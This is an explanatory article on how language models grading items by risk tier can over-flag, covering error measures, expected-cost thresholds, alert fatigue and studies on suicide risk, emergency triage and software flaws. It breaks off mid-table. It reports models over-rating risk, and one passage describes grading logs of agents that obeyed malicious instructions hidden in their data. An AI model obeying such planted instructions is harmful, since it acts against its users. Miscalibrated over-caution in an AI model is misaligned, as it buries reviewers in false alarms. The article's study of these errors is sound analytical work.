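# Over-caution and over-flagging when language models sort items by risk

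## Risk tiers, flags and the errors a classifier can make

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can sort text as well as write it. Doctors have tried them on triage notes, online platforms run them over posts, and AI companies apply them to the conversations people have with their products. In many of these jobs, the model assigns each item a level of risk, such as none, low, moderate or high, and somebody has to act on everything above a certain level. Over-flagging means that too many items are placed above that level when they belong below it. Reviewers lose time on false alarms and, after enough of them, stop trusting the rest. An often suspected cause is over-caution, the habit of choosing the higher level in unclear cases more often than the stakes justify. Builders ask for caution because the opposite error, labeling a dangerous case harmless,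 can do far more harm than a wasted review.

### From a message to a flag

*Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) defines text classification as assigning a category label to a short text. Engineers used to train classifiers on many labelled examples, but a language model can classify text by following a written instruction. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a model made for this purpose, takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a team can change the policy immediately, without retraining the model.

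Suppose a support forum uses a language model to sort incoming messages into four risk tiers. The instruction defines them as none (no sign of danger to anyone), low (distress, but no sign of danger), moderate (some danger, not immediate) and high (immediate danger). Staff must read every message the model rates moderate or high, so the boundary between low and moderate is the action line, and any label above it is a flag. Someone writes that they "can't do this any more" and that their landlord is coming on Friday. This message could be low or moderate. The model outputs one word, and if that word is "moderate", staff cannot tell from it whether the case was clear or nearly a toss-up.

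Real instructions can be almost as short. In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) had several models grade 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis. Their basic prompt gives each tier one line. "Indicator" covers tangential mentions and worry about somebody else; "Ideation" covers a passive wish to die without a plan; "Behavior" covers thoughts of a method or access to means; and "Attempt" covers an attempt, a farewell or an imminent plan. Four sample phrases follow, and the model must answer with a single letter. Each tier corresponds to a response. Indicator posts need nothing beyond available resources, Ideation calls for safety planning and follow-up, Behavior calls for prompt evaluation, and Attempt is a psychiatric emergency. A volunteer who offers follow-up would therefore act at a lower tier than an ambulance service would.

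Commercial filters make the threshold for blocking an explicit setting. The filters described in Google's *Safety and content filters* grade content as negligible, low, medium or high, and the customer chooses whether blocking starts at low, medium or high. Microsoft uses a scale from safe to high. For models in its catalogue that customers run through its serverless service, the default is to filter text from medium upward and images from low upward.

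A tier can grade how bad something is or how likely it is to be bad, and people easily confuse the two. Google scores probability and severity separately, and its sample output includes a response with a high probability of being dangerous content but only medium severity. Google's *Safety settings* gives the example that "The robot punched me" may be more likely to count as unsafe, while "The robot slashed me up" describes something worse. The sample spam policy in OpenAI's guide mixes both on one scale, with tiers for medium confidence, strong confidence and maximum severity. The forum's tiers grade severity. A rule that turns an uncertain "low" into "moderate" therefore records uncertainty as severity, and readers can't separate the two from the label alone.

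### Reading the errors

A classifier's label is judged by comparing it with a reference label, the tier that human experts or the eventual outcome assign to the item. The reference label can itself be wrong. In the study by Krishnan and colleagues, one psychiatrist labelled all 516 posts. Two others relabelled 20 of them, and the three never differed by more than one tier. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a better score agrees more closely with the first psychiatrist but is not necessarily more correct.

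Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, graded patients in two ways at a Hong Kong emergency department, where triage has five categories with target waiting times from zero to 180 minutes. Two senior nurses independently labelled each case using only the information available at triage, and a third settled their disagreements. Separately, the study graded patients by what happened to them afterwards.

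An item is over-rated if the model's tier is higher than the reference label and under-rated if it is lower; in medicine the words are over-triage and under-triage. A confusion matrix sets out all the combinations. The one below uses invented figures for 1,000 forum messages. Each row is a reference label and each column a model label. (Some authors swap rows and columns, so it pays to check.)

| Reference label | Model: none | Model: low | Model: moderate | Model: high | Total |
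|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 660 | 90 | 40 | 10 | 800 |
| Low | 12 | 50 | 43 | 15 | 120 |
| Moderate | 2 | 5 | 30 | 23 | 60 |
| High | 1 | 0 | 4 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 675 | 145 | 117 | 63 | 1,000 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right holds the 755 messages on which the model and the reference agree. The 221 messages to its right are over-rated and the 24 to its left are under-rated, so this model errs mostly by rating risk too high. The share of correct labels, 75.5%, doesn't show the direction of the errors. It is also a poor guide to usefulness, since a program that labeled every message "none" would score 80% without identifying anyone in danger.

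Because the tiers have an order, errors differ in size. A harmless message is three tiers off if it is placed in the high tier, but only one off if it is placed in the low tier. In *An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification*, Amigó, Mizzaro and colleagues (2020) make the same point about opinions, where mistaking a positive one for a negative one is worse than mistaking it for a neutral one. They also warn against treating the steps as equal, since the steps on a paper-reviewing scale from strong accept to strong reject may not mark equal differences in appreciation. Similarly, an error of three tiers is worse than an error of one tier in the same direction, but not necessarily three times as bad, because that depends on the consequences of each error.

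An error's effect depends on its size and on whether it crosses the action line, the point at which a rating requires staff to respond. In the matrix, 90 harmless messages were over-rated as low, which requires no response. Another 43 messages were over-rated by the same amount, from low to moderate, and staff have to review each of them. Of the 221 over-rated messages, 108 crossed the action line and 113 did not. Of the 24 under-rated messages, 8 crossed it, so staff will miss people they should have looked at.

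For this reason, a high share of labels within one tier of the reference, a common way of reporting results, does not rule out over-flagging. The invented classifier scores 93% on this measure, although 60% of its flags are wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a prompted model to rate Claude conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe for several risks, including the risk that the assistant would distort the user's view of reality. On a test set, over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one tier of the human rating. This is good evidence that larger errors were rare, but it does not show how often the model rated mild conversations as moderate. Those errors matter because several of the study's main results count conversations rated "moderate or severe".

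### Four fractions

An action line reduces the sixteen cells of the matrix to four groups: right flags (72), wrong flags (108), missed items (8) and items rightly left unflagged (812). The usual measures are fractions made from these counts. The last column of the table gives the same fractions for the main system that Wong and Wong tested, a language model that looks up triage guidelines and past cases before it answers. In that column, a flag means that the system assigned one of the three most urgent categories, and a patient belonged above the line if the later course was life-threatening or called for substantial acute treatment or admission.

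| Measure | In words | Forum example | Wong and Wong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Right flags ÷ all flags | 72/180 = 40% | 124/143 = 87% |
| Recall | Right flags ÷ all items that belong above the line | 72/80 = 90% | 124/130 = 95% |
| Specificity | Items rightly left alone ÷ all items that belong below the line | 812/920 = 88% | 77/96 = 80% |
| Base rate | Items that belong above the line ÷ all items | 80/1,000 = 8% | 130/226 = 58% |

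Recall and precision both start from the correct flags. Recall, which medical papers usually call "sensitivity", is the share of people in danger whom the model found, so it is useful to someone worried about missed cases. A reviewer with a full queue is more interested in precision, the share of flagged messages that deserve to be there.

The hospital system wrongly flags a larger share of low-risk cases than the forum system does, with a specificity of 80% against 88%, yet its precision is more than twice as high. Most of the difference comes from the base rate. More than half of the hospital's patients needed urgent care, so even a system that flagged fairly freely was usually right. On the forum, 92 of every 100 messages should not be flagged, and a modest error rate among them produces more wrong flags than there are messages that should be flagged.

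All four fractions depend on where the action line is, so a precision figure means almost nothing without it. If the forum decides that staff need to read only high messages, no label changes, but the flags drop from 180 to 63 and only 15 of those are right. Precision falls to 24%, recall to 75% and the base rate to 2%. Medicine has the same ambiguity. Wong and Wong ran their analysis with the line below category 3, to identify patients who must not end up in the slowest queue, and again with the line below category 2, to identify those who must be seen almost at once.

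### Over-caution and over-flagging

Writers in this field use key terms inconsistently. "Flag" can mean any detection, and "over-cautious" can describe an instruction, a model or a set of false alarms. "Conservative" is the most confusing term, because Krishnan and colleagues use it for a prompt that tells the model to choose the higher tier when in doubt, while other writers use it for a classifier that is slow to flag. From here on, a conservative instruction is one that tells the model to choose the higher tier when in doubt. Over-caution is a rule or tendency that resolves doubt in favor of the higher tier more often than the harm from each kind of error justifies. Over-flagging is the result the reviewer sees when too many items that belong below the action line are placed above it.

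A rule for handling doubt can lower an item's risk tier as well as raise it. Under the sample spam policy in OpenAI's guide, a model should lower the severity by one tier and seek clarification if a case is unclear. But mere suspicion of automated posting is enough for the "likely spam" tier or higher. Whether doubt raises or lowers the tier therefore depends on what the doubt is about, so it would be hard to call the policy as a whole cautious or lax.

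Over-caution can occur without over-flagging. Suppose the forum instructs the model to choose high whenever it is unsure whether a message is moderate or high, but gives no instruction about the other boundaries. That rule could account for all 23 moderate messages in the high column. Without the rule, staff would still receive the same 180 flags, and the same 72 would be right. The rule does make the order of the queue less useful, because only 15 of the 63 messages marked high are emergencies.

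Telling a model to choose the higher tier when in doubt does not guarantee higher labels either. In Krishnan and colleagues' study, one prompt told Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to "choose the HIGHER level" when uncertain between two adjacent tiers. The model still recognised only 94 of the 212 top-tier posts and rated the other 118 lower. These figures count only missed emergencies, so they cannot rule out over-rating further down the scale. Such a rule applies only when the model treats a case as doubtful, so it has no effect when the model confidently misreads a post.

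Over-flagging can also occur without over-caution. The same study tested OpenAI's moderation service, which takes no instructions and returns numerical scores for self-harm content. It divided the scores into four tiers by hand to fit their distribution. In the better of two versions, 69 of 123 Behavior posts and 21 of 54 Ideation posts were classified as Attempt. The service had no rule about how to treat doubtful cases. It was built to detect self-harm content, not to grade it, and its scores for neighbouring tiers overlap so much that no cut points separate them cleanly. Whether all 90 errors count as over-flagging depends, again, on which tiers require action. For an emergency team that responds only to Attempt, all 90 are false alarms. For a reviewer who must look at everything from Behavior upward, only the 21 Ideation posts are false alarms, because the 69 Behavior posts belonged in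 the queue anyway.

Badly drawn criteria have the same effect on a language model. If the forum's instruction put every mention of death in the high tier, a model with no uncertainty about a message on a grandmother's funeral would still put it there, because the instruction requires it. Rewriting the criteria would help with that message, but removing an instruction to be conservative would not. Rewriting them would do little about a model that interprets the criteria correctly and still chooses a higher tier than they support.

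## Deciding which errors cost most

In the invented forum example, the model wrongly flagged 108 messages and missed 8 that staff should have read. Whether it was too cautious depends on how much worse a missed message is than a wasted review. Even a rough estimate of that ratio is enough to calculate how likely danger must be before a message is worth flagging.

### The expected-cost rule

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from the principle that the best label is the one with the lowest expected cost, even if another label is more likely to be true. For example, a bank may reasonably refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

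Suppose a message has probability p of belonging above the action line. If the model flags it, there is a 1 − p chance that staff waste a review. If the model leaves it alone, there is a chance p that they miss someone in danger. Flagging has the lower expected cost when

p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

which rearranges to

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss)).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for flagging a message is a 50% chance that it needs a response. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. Of 21 messages exactly at that threshold, one on average needs a response, and reviewing the other 20 does as much harm as missing that one would. A model could follow this rule perfectly and still produce far more false alarms than correct flags, so a large number of false alarms does not prove over-caution.

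The rule requires a probability, but the forum's model returns only a label. Staff can estimate the probability by checking how often messages with each label turned out to need a response. The table does this for the invented matrix. Its last column divides the number of messages that didn't need a response by the number that did. Reading every message with a given label is worthwhile if one miss is worse than that many false alarms.

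| Model's label | Messages | Belong above the line | Share | Break-even cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 675 | 3 | 0.4% | 224 |
| Low | 145 | 5 | 3.4% | 28 |
| Moderate | 117 | 34 | 29% | 2.4 |
| High | 63 | 38 | 60% | 0.7 |

At a ratio of 20, the forum's action line is in the right place, because moderate messages are well worth reading and low ones fall just short. At a ratio of 30, staff should also read the low messages, which means 145 more reviews to find five people. Any ratio between 2.4 and 28 leads to the same action line, so colleagues who disagree about the exact figure within that range may not need to settle it.

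An easy mistake is to measure costs from different starting points. Elkan criticises a published set of loan data whose cost table includes a cost for refusing a good customer but none for refusing a bad one, although the bank ends up with the same cash either way. The forum would make a similar mistake if it counted the cost of a review only when the message turned out to be harmless, because serious messages also take time to read. If a review costs 1 and a miss costs 20, counting every review raises the threshold only from 4.8% to 5%. If a miss costs 2, it raises the threshold from 33% to 50%.

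### Costs across four tiers

With four tiers, every combination of label and true tier needs its own cost. Lecture slides from SLDS LMU, a machine learning group in Munich, give a rule that works for any number of classes, which is that the best label is the one with the lowest expected cost. A label's expected cost is the probability of each true class multiplied by the cost of using that label for it, summed over all the classes.

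Suppose the forum sends an automatic reply with helpline numbers to messages labeled "low", puts "moderate" messages in the day's review queue, and has a staff member stop other work to respond to "high" ones. The table shows how bad each error is compared with giving the right label, measured in unnecessary routine reviews. The second column gives invented probabilities for the message about the landlord.

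| True tier | Probability | Label: none | Label: low | Label: moderate | Label: high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
| Low | 70% | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Moderate | 17% | 20 | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| High | 3% | 100 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Expected cost | | 6.75 | 6.41 | 2.00 | 4.68 |

The label with the lowest expected loss is "moderate", even though there is an 80% chance that the message needs no response from staff. If the probability of immediate danger rose to 10% and the probability of "low" fell to 63%, "high" would have the lowest expected loss.

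Elkan points out that if one label never costs more than another, whatever the truth, there is no reason to choose the other. If a builder worries only about misses and enters zero for every kind of over-rating, the "high" column contains only zeros, and labeling every message high minimizes the total cost. A builder who wants the model to separate tiers therefore has to give false alarms a cost above zero.

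### Where the errors fell in a test on suicide risk

In *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*, Holley, Daly and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI models on the same four tiers. They had GPT-4o Mini write 500 entries in the style of patients using a mental health app's journal. Two clinicians selected 295 that could pass as human-written, and a member of the team chose 125 of these for variety. Five other clinicians then graded each entry as no, low, moderate or high risk, with no required protocol. Five models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, graded the same entries, and an ensemble combined their answers into a consensus. Moderate and high counted as "intervene", which is the same threshold for action as the forum's.

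| Tier | Clinicians' consensus | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 31 |
| Low | 20 | 40 |
| Moderate | 31 | 34 |
| High | 19 | 20 |

The ensemble chose the same tier as the clinicians for 82 of the 125 entries (65.6%) and agreed with them about whether to intervene on 115 (92%). Only 10 of the 43 disagreements about tier were therefore also disagreements about whether to intervene. The ensemble missed 3 of the 50 entries that called for intervention (94% sensitivity) and raised false alarms on 7 of the other 75 (91% specificity).

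The largest gap is in the lowest tier. The ensemble rated only 31 entries "none", so it must have over-rated at least 24 of the 55 that the clinicians put there. At most seven of those can have been false alarms, so at least 17 moved only from "none" to "low". If a "low" rating calls for no response, these errors have almost no practical effect. The exact-agreement figure alone would then make the ensemble look much worse than it would to a clinician who received its alerts.

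All the models caught between 92% and 96% of the entries that called for intervention, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's specificity was only 47%. It raised about 40 false alarms, against 7 for the ensemble, and caught at most one more entry that called for intervention. It would be the better choice only if a miss did more harm than about 33 false alarms.

Some of the remaining disagreement reflects hard cases. The clinicians agreed exactly with each other 56% of the time, and 7 of the ensemble's 10 disagreements over intervention fell among the 42 entries that they had graded with the least confidence. The test conditions were also easier than those of a working service. GPT-4o Mini wrote the synthetic entries and helped to grade them. Of the entries, 40% called for intervention, far more than in most streams of messages, so a smaller share of flags would probably be correct in practice. Newer models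 have since replaced all five, but the pattern of many disagreements and few wrong alerts can occur with any model.

### When reviewers run out of time

The 4.8% threshold is based on the assumption that a false alarm wastes one review and does no other harm, which is reasonable while reviewers have time to spare. If forum staff can read only 90 of the 180 flagged messages, and take them in order of arrival, they will find about 36 of the 72 people they should respond to. Each wrong flag they open displaces another flagged message with a 40% chance of being serious, so it counts as 40% of a miss, or eight units instead of one. A message therefore belongs in the queue only if it is more likely to be serious than the one it displaces, which raises the break-even probability from about 5% to 40%.

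Good tiers reduce the problem. If staff first read the 63 messages rated high and then 27 of those rated moderate, they can expect to find about 46 people instead of 36. They lose this advantage if the model rates nearly everything high.

Hospitals face the same problem with beds. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, calculated the net benefit of a hypothetical model for intensive care admissions, meaning the good it would do minus the harm from false alarms. Limiting the number of available beds, for example to three, reduced the net benefit. Converting surgical beds for very high-risk patients recovered some of it, but each false alarm then carried a higher penalty.

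Ferzana (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, simulated 500 emergency patients competing for 50 imaging slots and 30 monitored beds. Giving places to the patients who stood to benefit most produced 18–25% more total benefit than giving them to anyone above a fixed risk threshold until places ran out. Both policies used equally accurate predictions. The result is partly built in, because the simulation scored both policies on total benefit, which the benefit-based policy tries to maximise. The advantage also grew as places became scarcer, which is more informative, because that is when a fixed threshold is most likely to give places to patients who would benefit less.

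A primary care doctor quoted in *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting* estimated 2 to 3 minutes per alert and 60 to 70 alerts a day, which adds up to 2 to 3.5 hours a day on top of seeing patients.

Reviewers can also stop responding to alerts even when they have time to read them, which doctors call alert fatigue. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations. One was overload, where clinicians get too many alerts and too few are informative. The other was desensitization, where people respond less and less to repeated alerts. The data covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013, and included about 1.27 million care reminders and 326,000 drug alerts.

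The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit. The likelihood fell by another 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients or visits made no difference, and responses to six new reminders did not steadily decline.

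This supports overload more than desensitization and suggests that cutting uninformative flags would help more than cutting reviewers' other work, but the evidence is observational. Ancker and colleagues could not check over a million alerts by hand, so they used repeats as a stand-in for false alarms, and clinicians may have been right to dismiss many of them. They also cite an earlier review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share clinicians overrode.

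Evidence from hospital wards is mixed but leans the same way. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies that looked at alerts, of which 30 reported negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. In some of them, staff ignored alarms or switched them off. A lack of complaints doesn't necessarily mean that alerts are working well. One person interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported no fatigue because staff did not rely on the alerts.

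None of this research concerns flags from language models, but it gives a reason to doubt that more flags always mean fewer misses, since a reviewer who has stopped paying attention will miss cases that the model flagged.

### Why err upward

The case for caution starts from misses that can't be undone. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system detected a ChatGPT account that broke its rules. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI said it sent the account to human review and then banned it, but did not refer it to the police because it had not identified credible and imminent planning. Eight months later the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five children at a school. DW reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for not alerting the police. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent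 policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026), the company has since changed its rules and would have referred the case to the police under the new ones.

The automated system had flagged the account, so a more cautious classifier would have changed nothing. The miss occurred at the stricter threshold for involving the police. We can't tell from this case how many harmless people would have been reported to the police along with the killer if that threshold had been lower. But the case does show why a miss can be far more harmful than a false alarm.

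False alarms are also easier to correct than misses, because a reviewer can close a wrongly flagged message but may never see one that should have been flagged.

Trauma medicine has official limits for both errors. Ambulance crews in the United States have to decide which injured people need a specialised trauma center. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) gives targets that allow crews to take at most 5% of seriously injured patients to other hospitals, but up to 35% of patients with lesser injuries to trauma centers. The limit is stricter for seriously injured patients because the choice of hospital can affect their survival. In one study the paper cites, seriously injured adults had 25% lower one-year mortality in top-level trauma centers.

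By these standards, the invented forum model is not cautious enough. It flags 12% of the messages that belong below the action line, well within the limit for false flags, but it misses 10% of those above the line, twice the limit for misses. The model would seem too cautious if we judged it by the share of its flags that are wrong, which is 60%.

Real ambulance services often miss too many patients as well. In *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*, Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues (2026) studied 281,268 injured patients in Ontario and found under-triage of 63.5% and over-triage of 12.3%. Even so, 53% of the patients who went straight to a trauma center had only minor injuries, because minor injuries are so common that a small share of them can account for half the patients there.

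The official limits are judgments, and they change. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* gives a Dutch under-triage limit of 10%, twice the American limit, and reports no universal agreement on acceptable over-triage. The American College of Surgeons tightened its acceptable range for over-triage from 30–50% to 25–35% in 2014, according to *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®*.

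### What wrong flags cost

Over-triage can cause misses. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warns that taking every injured patient to a top-level trauma center would leave less room for those who need that level of care. Someone in danger may also wait longer if crisis counselors or emergency teams are busy with a false alarm.

False alarms also burden the people whose messages are flagged. Gaggle, an American company, sells software that monitors what students write on school accounts. School officials in Lawrence, Kansas, judged almost two-thirds of more than 1,200 Gaggle alerts to be nonissues, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025). Over 200 of the false alarms came from homework.

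Some alerts have led to much more than a wasted review. WUSF (2025), which carried the same report, described a girl whose joke set off an alert. A court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, ordered a psychological evaluation and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days. Inquirer reported that school alerts in Florida led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations. That figure doesn't separate students in real danger from the rest, but a lawyer quoted in the report said many children remember such examinations as traumatic and damaging.

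Gaggle's chief executive replied that the school had not used the system properly and should have treated the girl's case as a teachable moment. Educators also told the Associated Press that alerts had saved lives. Gaggle claims to have saved 5,790 students between 2018 and 2023. The digital rights group EFF criticises that figure because Gaggle designed the measure and keeps the workings of its system secret. Without a reliable count, nobody can say whether the lives saved justified the wrong flags in Lawrence.

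The damage also depends on whether people can get a mistake reversed. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, describes a couple who lost the Facebook and Instagram accounts of their English-teaching business, which had nearly a million followers. Meta rejected their appeal and ruled out another review. In another case, hackers seized the accounts of a woman who ran a community group, and Meta then deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. Meta says its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff while catching 10% more violations, and that older tools were responsible for the bans reporters raised. If those figures are right, the new tools reduced both kinds of error, which moving a threshold cannot do.

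Caution can do harm even when no one takes action against the person. Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that overly cautious health advice can contribute to anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and lead to needless checking, doctors' visits and tests. Their evidence is thin, since they put only 21 questions to three chatbots. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found only four real-world studies of automated triage tools, all of them rule-based. Over-triage ranged from 8% to 29% and under-triage from 2% to 17.2%. In one study, 60% of the over-triaged users intended to follow the advice. None of the studies assessed harm directly, so we can't tell from them which error did more damage.

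### One threshold for each response

Both sides make concessions. Newgard and colleagues prefer over-triage to under-triage but describe it as an overuse of limited resources, and the targets they cite limit it. Guo and colleagues accept that "better safe than sorry" may suit typical users with legitimate health concerns. The remaining dispute is mostly about how bad a false alarm is, which depends on what happens after the flag.

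A private reading by a trained counselor may do a twentieth as much harm as a miss, which gives the threshold of 4.8%. An unnecessary police visit does more harm. If it does a tenth as much as a miss, the threshold is 9%, and if it does half as much, 33%. The same service can therefore have its staff read items on weak evidence and still require much stronger evidence before anyone calls the police.

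## Which way models err before they are told to be careful

A builder needs to know which way a model already errs before adding an instruction about doubtful cases. Telling the model to choose the higher tier may help if it misses emergencies, but will probably make things worse if it already treats too much as urgent. Published tests have found both kinds of error. Several older models rated software flaws far too high, while in a medical comparison from July 2026, two of three chatbots rated patients' problems too low more often than too high.

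Signed bias, a common measure of whether a model tends to rate too high or too low, is the average of the model's tier minus the reference tier. It is positive when over-rating outweighs under-rating. For the invented forum matrix it is +0.27. The figure depends partly on the mix of items, because a model can only err upward on an item in the lowest tier and only downward on one in the highest. Since 80% of the forum's messages belong in the lowest tier, a program that picked tiers at random would score about +1.2 on them overall, even though it chose high tiers no more often than low ones.

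### Over-rating of software flaws, trials and agent logs

*Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 384 real software vulnerabilities. All four models are now old. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini Flash 1.5 date from 2024, and DeepSeek R1 dates from January 2025. The models sorted the vulnerabilities using a US scheme with four outcomes. "Track" and "Track*" call for a fix on the normal schedule, "Attend" for a faster fix, and "Act" for a fix as soon as possible, so the threshold for faster action is between Track* and Attend.

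The models answered four questions about each flaw: whether attackers already exploit it, whether they could automate the attack, how much control it gives them, and how badly it could hurt the organization and the public. A fixed decision tree turned the answers into an outcome. Al Haddad and colleagues produced the reference labels by putting answers from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, through the same tree. CISA doesn't answer the last question, which depends on the organization, so the researchers invented a national power company, a supermarket chain and a small-town leisure center. Each model produced 41,472 results across twelve prompting techniques, with three runs of each prompt.

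| Model | Over-rated | Under-rated | Over-rated, as a share of items below the top tier | Under-rated, as a share of items above the bottom tier | Share flagged (Attend or Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 26,590 | 810 | 66% | 9% | 66% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18,015 | 1,868 | 45% | 22% | 46% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 11,894 | 1,001 | 30% | 12% | 28% |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 7,709 | 5,113 | 19% | 60% | 16% |

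Every model over-rated more items than it under-rated, and Claude 3 Haiku over-rated 33 times as many. But 79% of the reference labels were Track, the lowest tier, so the models had far more chances to over-rate than to under-rate. The two middle columns allow for this by counting only the items on which each error was possible. By that measure, three of the models still over-rated more often than they under-rated. Gemini Flash 1.5 did not, since it under-rated 60% of the items it could have under-rated. In at least 1,945 of those cases, it rated a Track* item as Track, which changes only how closely someone monitors the flaw.

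All four models over-flagged. Only 7.6% of the reference labels were Attend or Act, so even if Claude 3 Haiku had found them all, about 88% of its flags would have been wrong. The same calculation gives 53% for Gemini Flash 1.5.

A small bias toward high risk on each of several questions can grow when a system combines the answers. *ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that helps medical reviewers judge whether flaws in a clinical trial could have biased its results. Reviewers answer up to 22 questions in five areas, and flowcharts turn the answers into a verdict of low risk, some concerns or high risk. Of 276 child health trials, human reviewers using the tool rated 47 as high risk, while the tool on its own rated 101 as high risk. If one wrongly raised area were enough to raise the overall verdict, an independent 10% chance of wrongly raising each of the five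 areas would wrongly raise 41% of verdicts.

The 101 verdicts apparently came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model in the tool when the reviewers used it in early 2024. The reviewers could see the model's answers, which may have drawn their verdicts closer to the model's and made the gap look smaller than it was. When two reviewers rated the same 20 trials, one chose "some concerns" or "high risk" more readily than the other, so how much the model appears to over-rate risk depends partly on whose verdicts serve as the reference.

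Chintalapati and colleagues also tested four models on a separate set of 245 trials. The stronger ones (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) too often answered "no information" when the human reviewers had found an answer. When GPT-4o gave that response, the reviewers agreed only 37% of the time. Such answers tend to lead to worse verdicts in the flowcharts, so caution on small questions can become over-rating. This can't explain the 101 high-risk verdicts if GPT-3.5 Turbo produced them, because that model almost never answered "no information".

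Newer models had a much smaller upward bias in a test on the actions of AI agents. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) used logs of agents that could send email, edit calendars and share files, and that had encountered malicious instructions hidden in their data. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash graded 188 logs on a seven-level scale, from no harm to a chain of increasingly harmful actions. A program assigned the reference labels by applying fixed rules to each log and the attacker's stated goal.

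The signed bias was +0.20 for GPT-5.5, +0.30 for Claude Opus 4.8 and +0.01 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Half the logs were harmless, so any error on those was upward. A typical false alarm was an ordinary message to someone outside the organization that a judge mistook for part of the attack. All three judges rated each of the sample's three escalating chains two levels too low. Gemini's average is close to zero because its false alarms on less serious logs cancelled out its misses on the most serious ones. Its errors total roughly eight levels upward and seven downward, and the three chains account for six of the seven.

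The judges' prompt opened by calling the model a careful security evaluator, so it was not completely neutral. But it also defined normal completion of the user's own request as harmless, which should have worked against false alarms.

### Emergency patients and respiratory questions

In the largest medical test, models over-rated risk on one question and erred in both directions on another. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, gave seven models from 2025 the records of 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki. The models assigned one of five triage levels and predicted whether the patient needed admission. Twenty-five emergency physicians had assigned the reference triage levels when the patients arrived. In the table, a positive bias means over-rating (the original scale runs the other way).

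| Model | Signed bias in triage | Exact agreement with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant | +0.15 | 40.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +0.22 | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | +0.26 | 39.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | +0.38 | 43.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.46 | 48.0% |
| Qwen 3 | +0.67 | 36.7% |
| Grok 4.0 | +0.74 | 34.2% |

All seven models over-rated urgency on average. GPT-5 Instant had the smallest bias, but it disagreed with the physicians on 60% of patients, so many of its errors must have cancelled out in the average. If every error was one level, it over-rated about 37% of patients and under-rated 22%. DeepSeek's bias was slightly larger, but under the same assumption it under-rated only about 9%.

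The same models differed in which way they erred when predicting hospital admission. Qwen 3 predicted admission for about 79% of the patients whom physicians admitted, but also for about 43% of those they sent home. GPT-5 Instant recognized fewer than 25% of admissions, although it had slightly over-rated urgency. GPT-5 Thinking also missed more admissions than it wrongly predicted. Claude Sonnet 4 was fairly balanced, correctly identifying about 75% of admissions and 76% of discharges. A builder therefore can't assume that a model will err in the same direction on different questions, even for the same patients.

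The physicians had also seen the patients, while the models had only the written record. Staff sometimes left out vital signs, mainly for patients with clearly minor problems. A model might have rated some of those patients higher because the record didn't show that they looked well, but Nedos and colleagues did not test this.

The most recent comparison is *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026). In July 2026, the researchers put 150 respiratory questions, a third of which described emergencies, to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1. The prompt asked only for a clear and concise answer to a patient. Respiratory physicians who didn't know which model had written each answer then assigned its advice to one of five levels, from home care to immediate emergency care.

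| Model | Under-rated, all 150 | Over-rated, all 150 | Under-rated, 50 emergencies | Under-rated, other 100 | Over-rated, other 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
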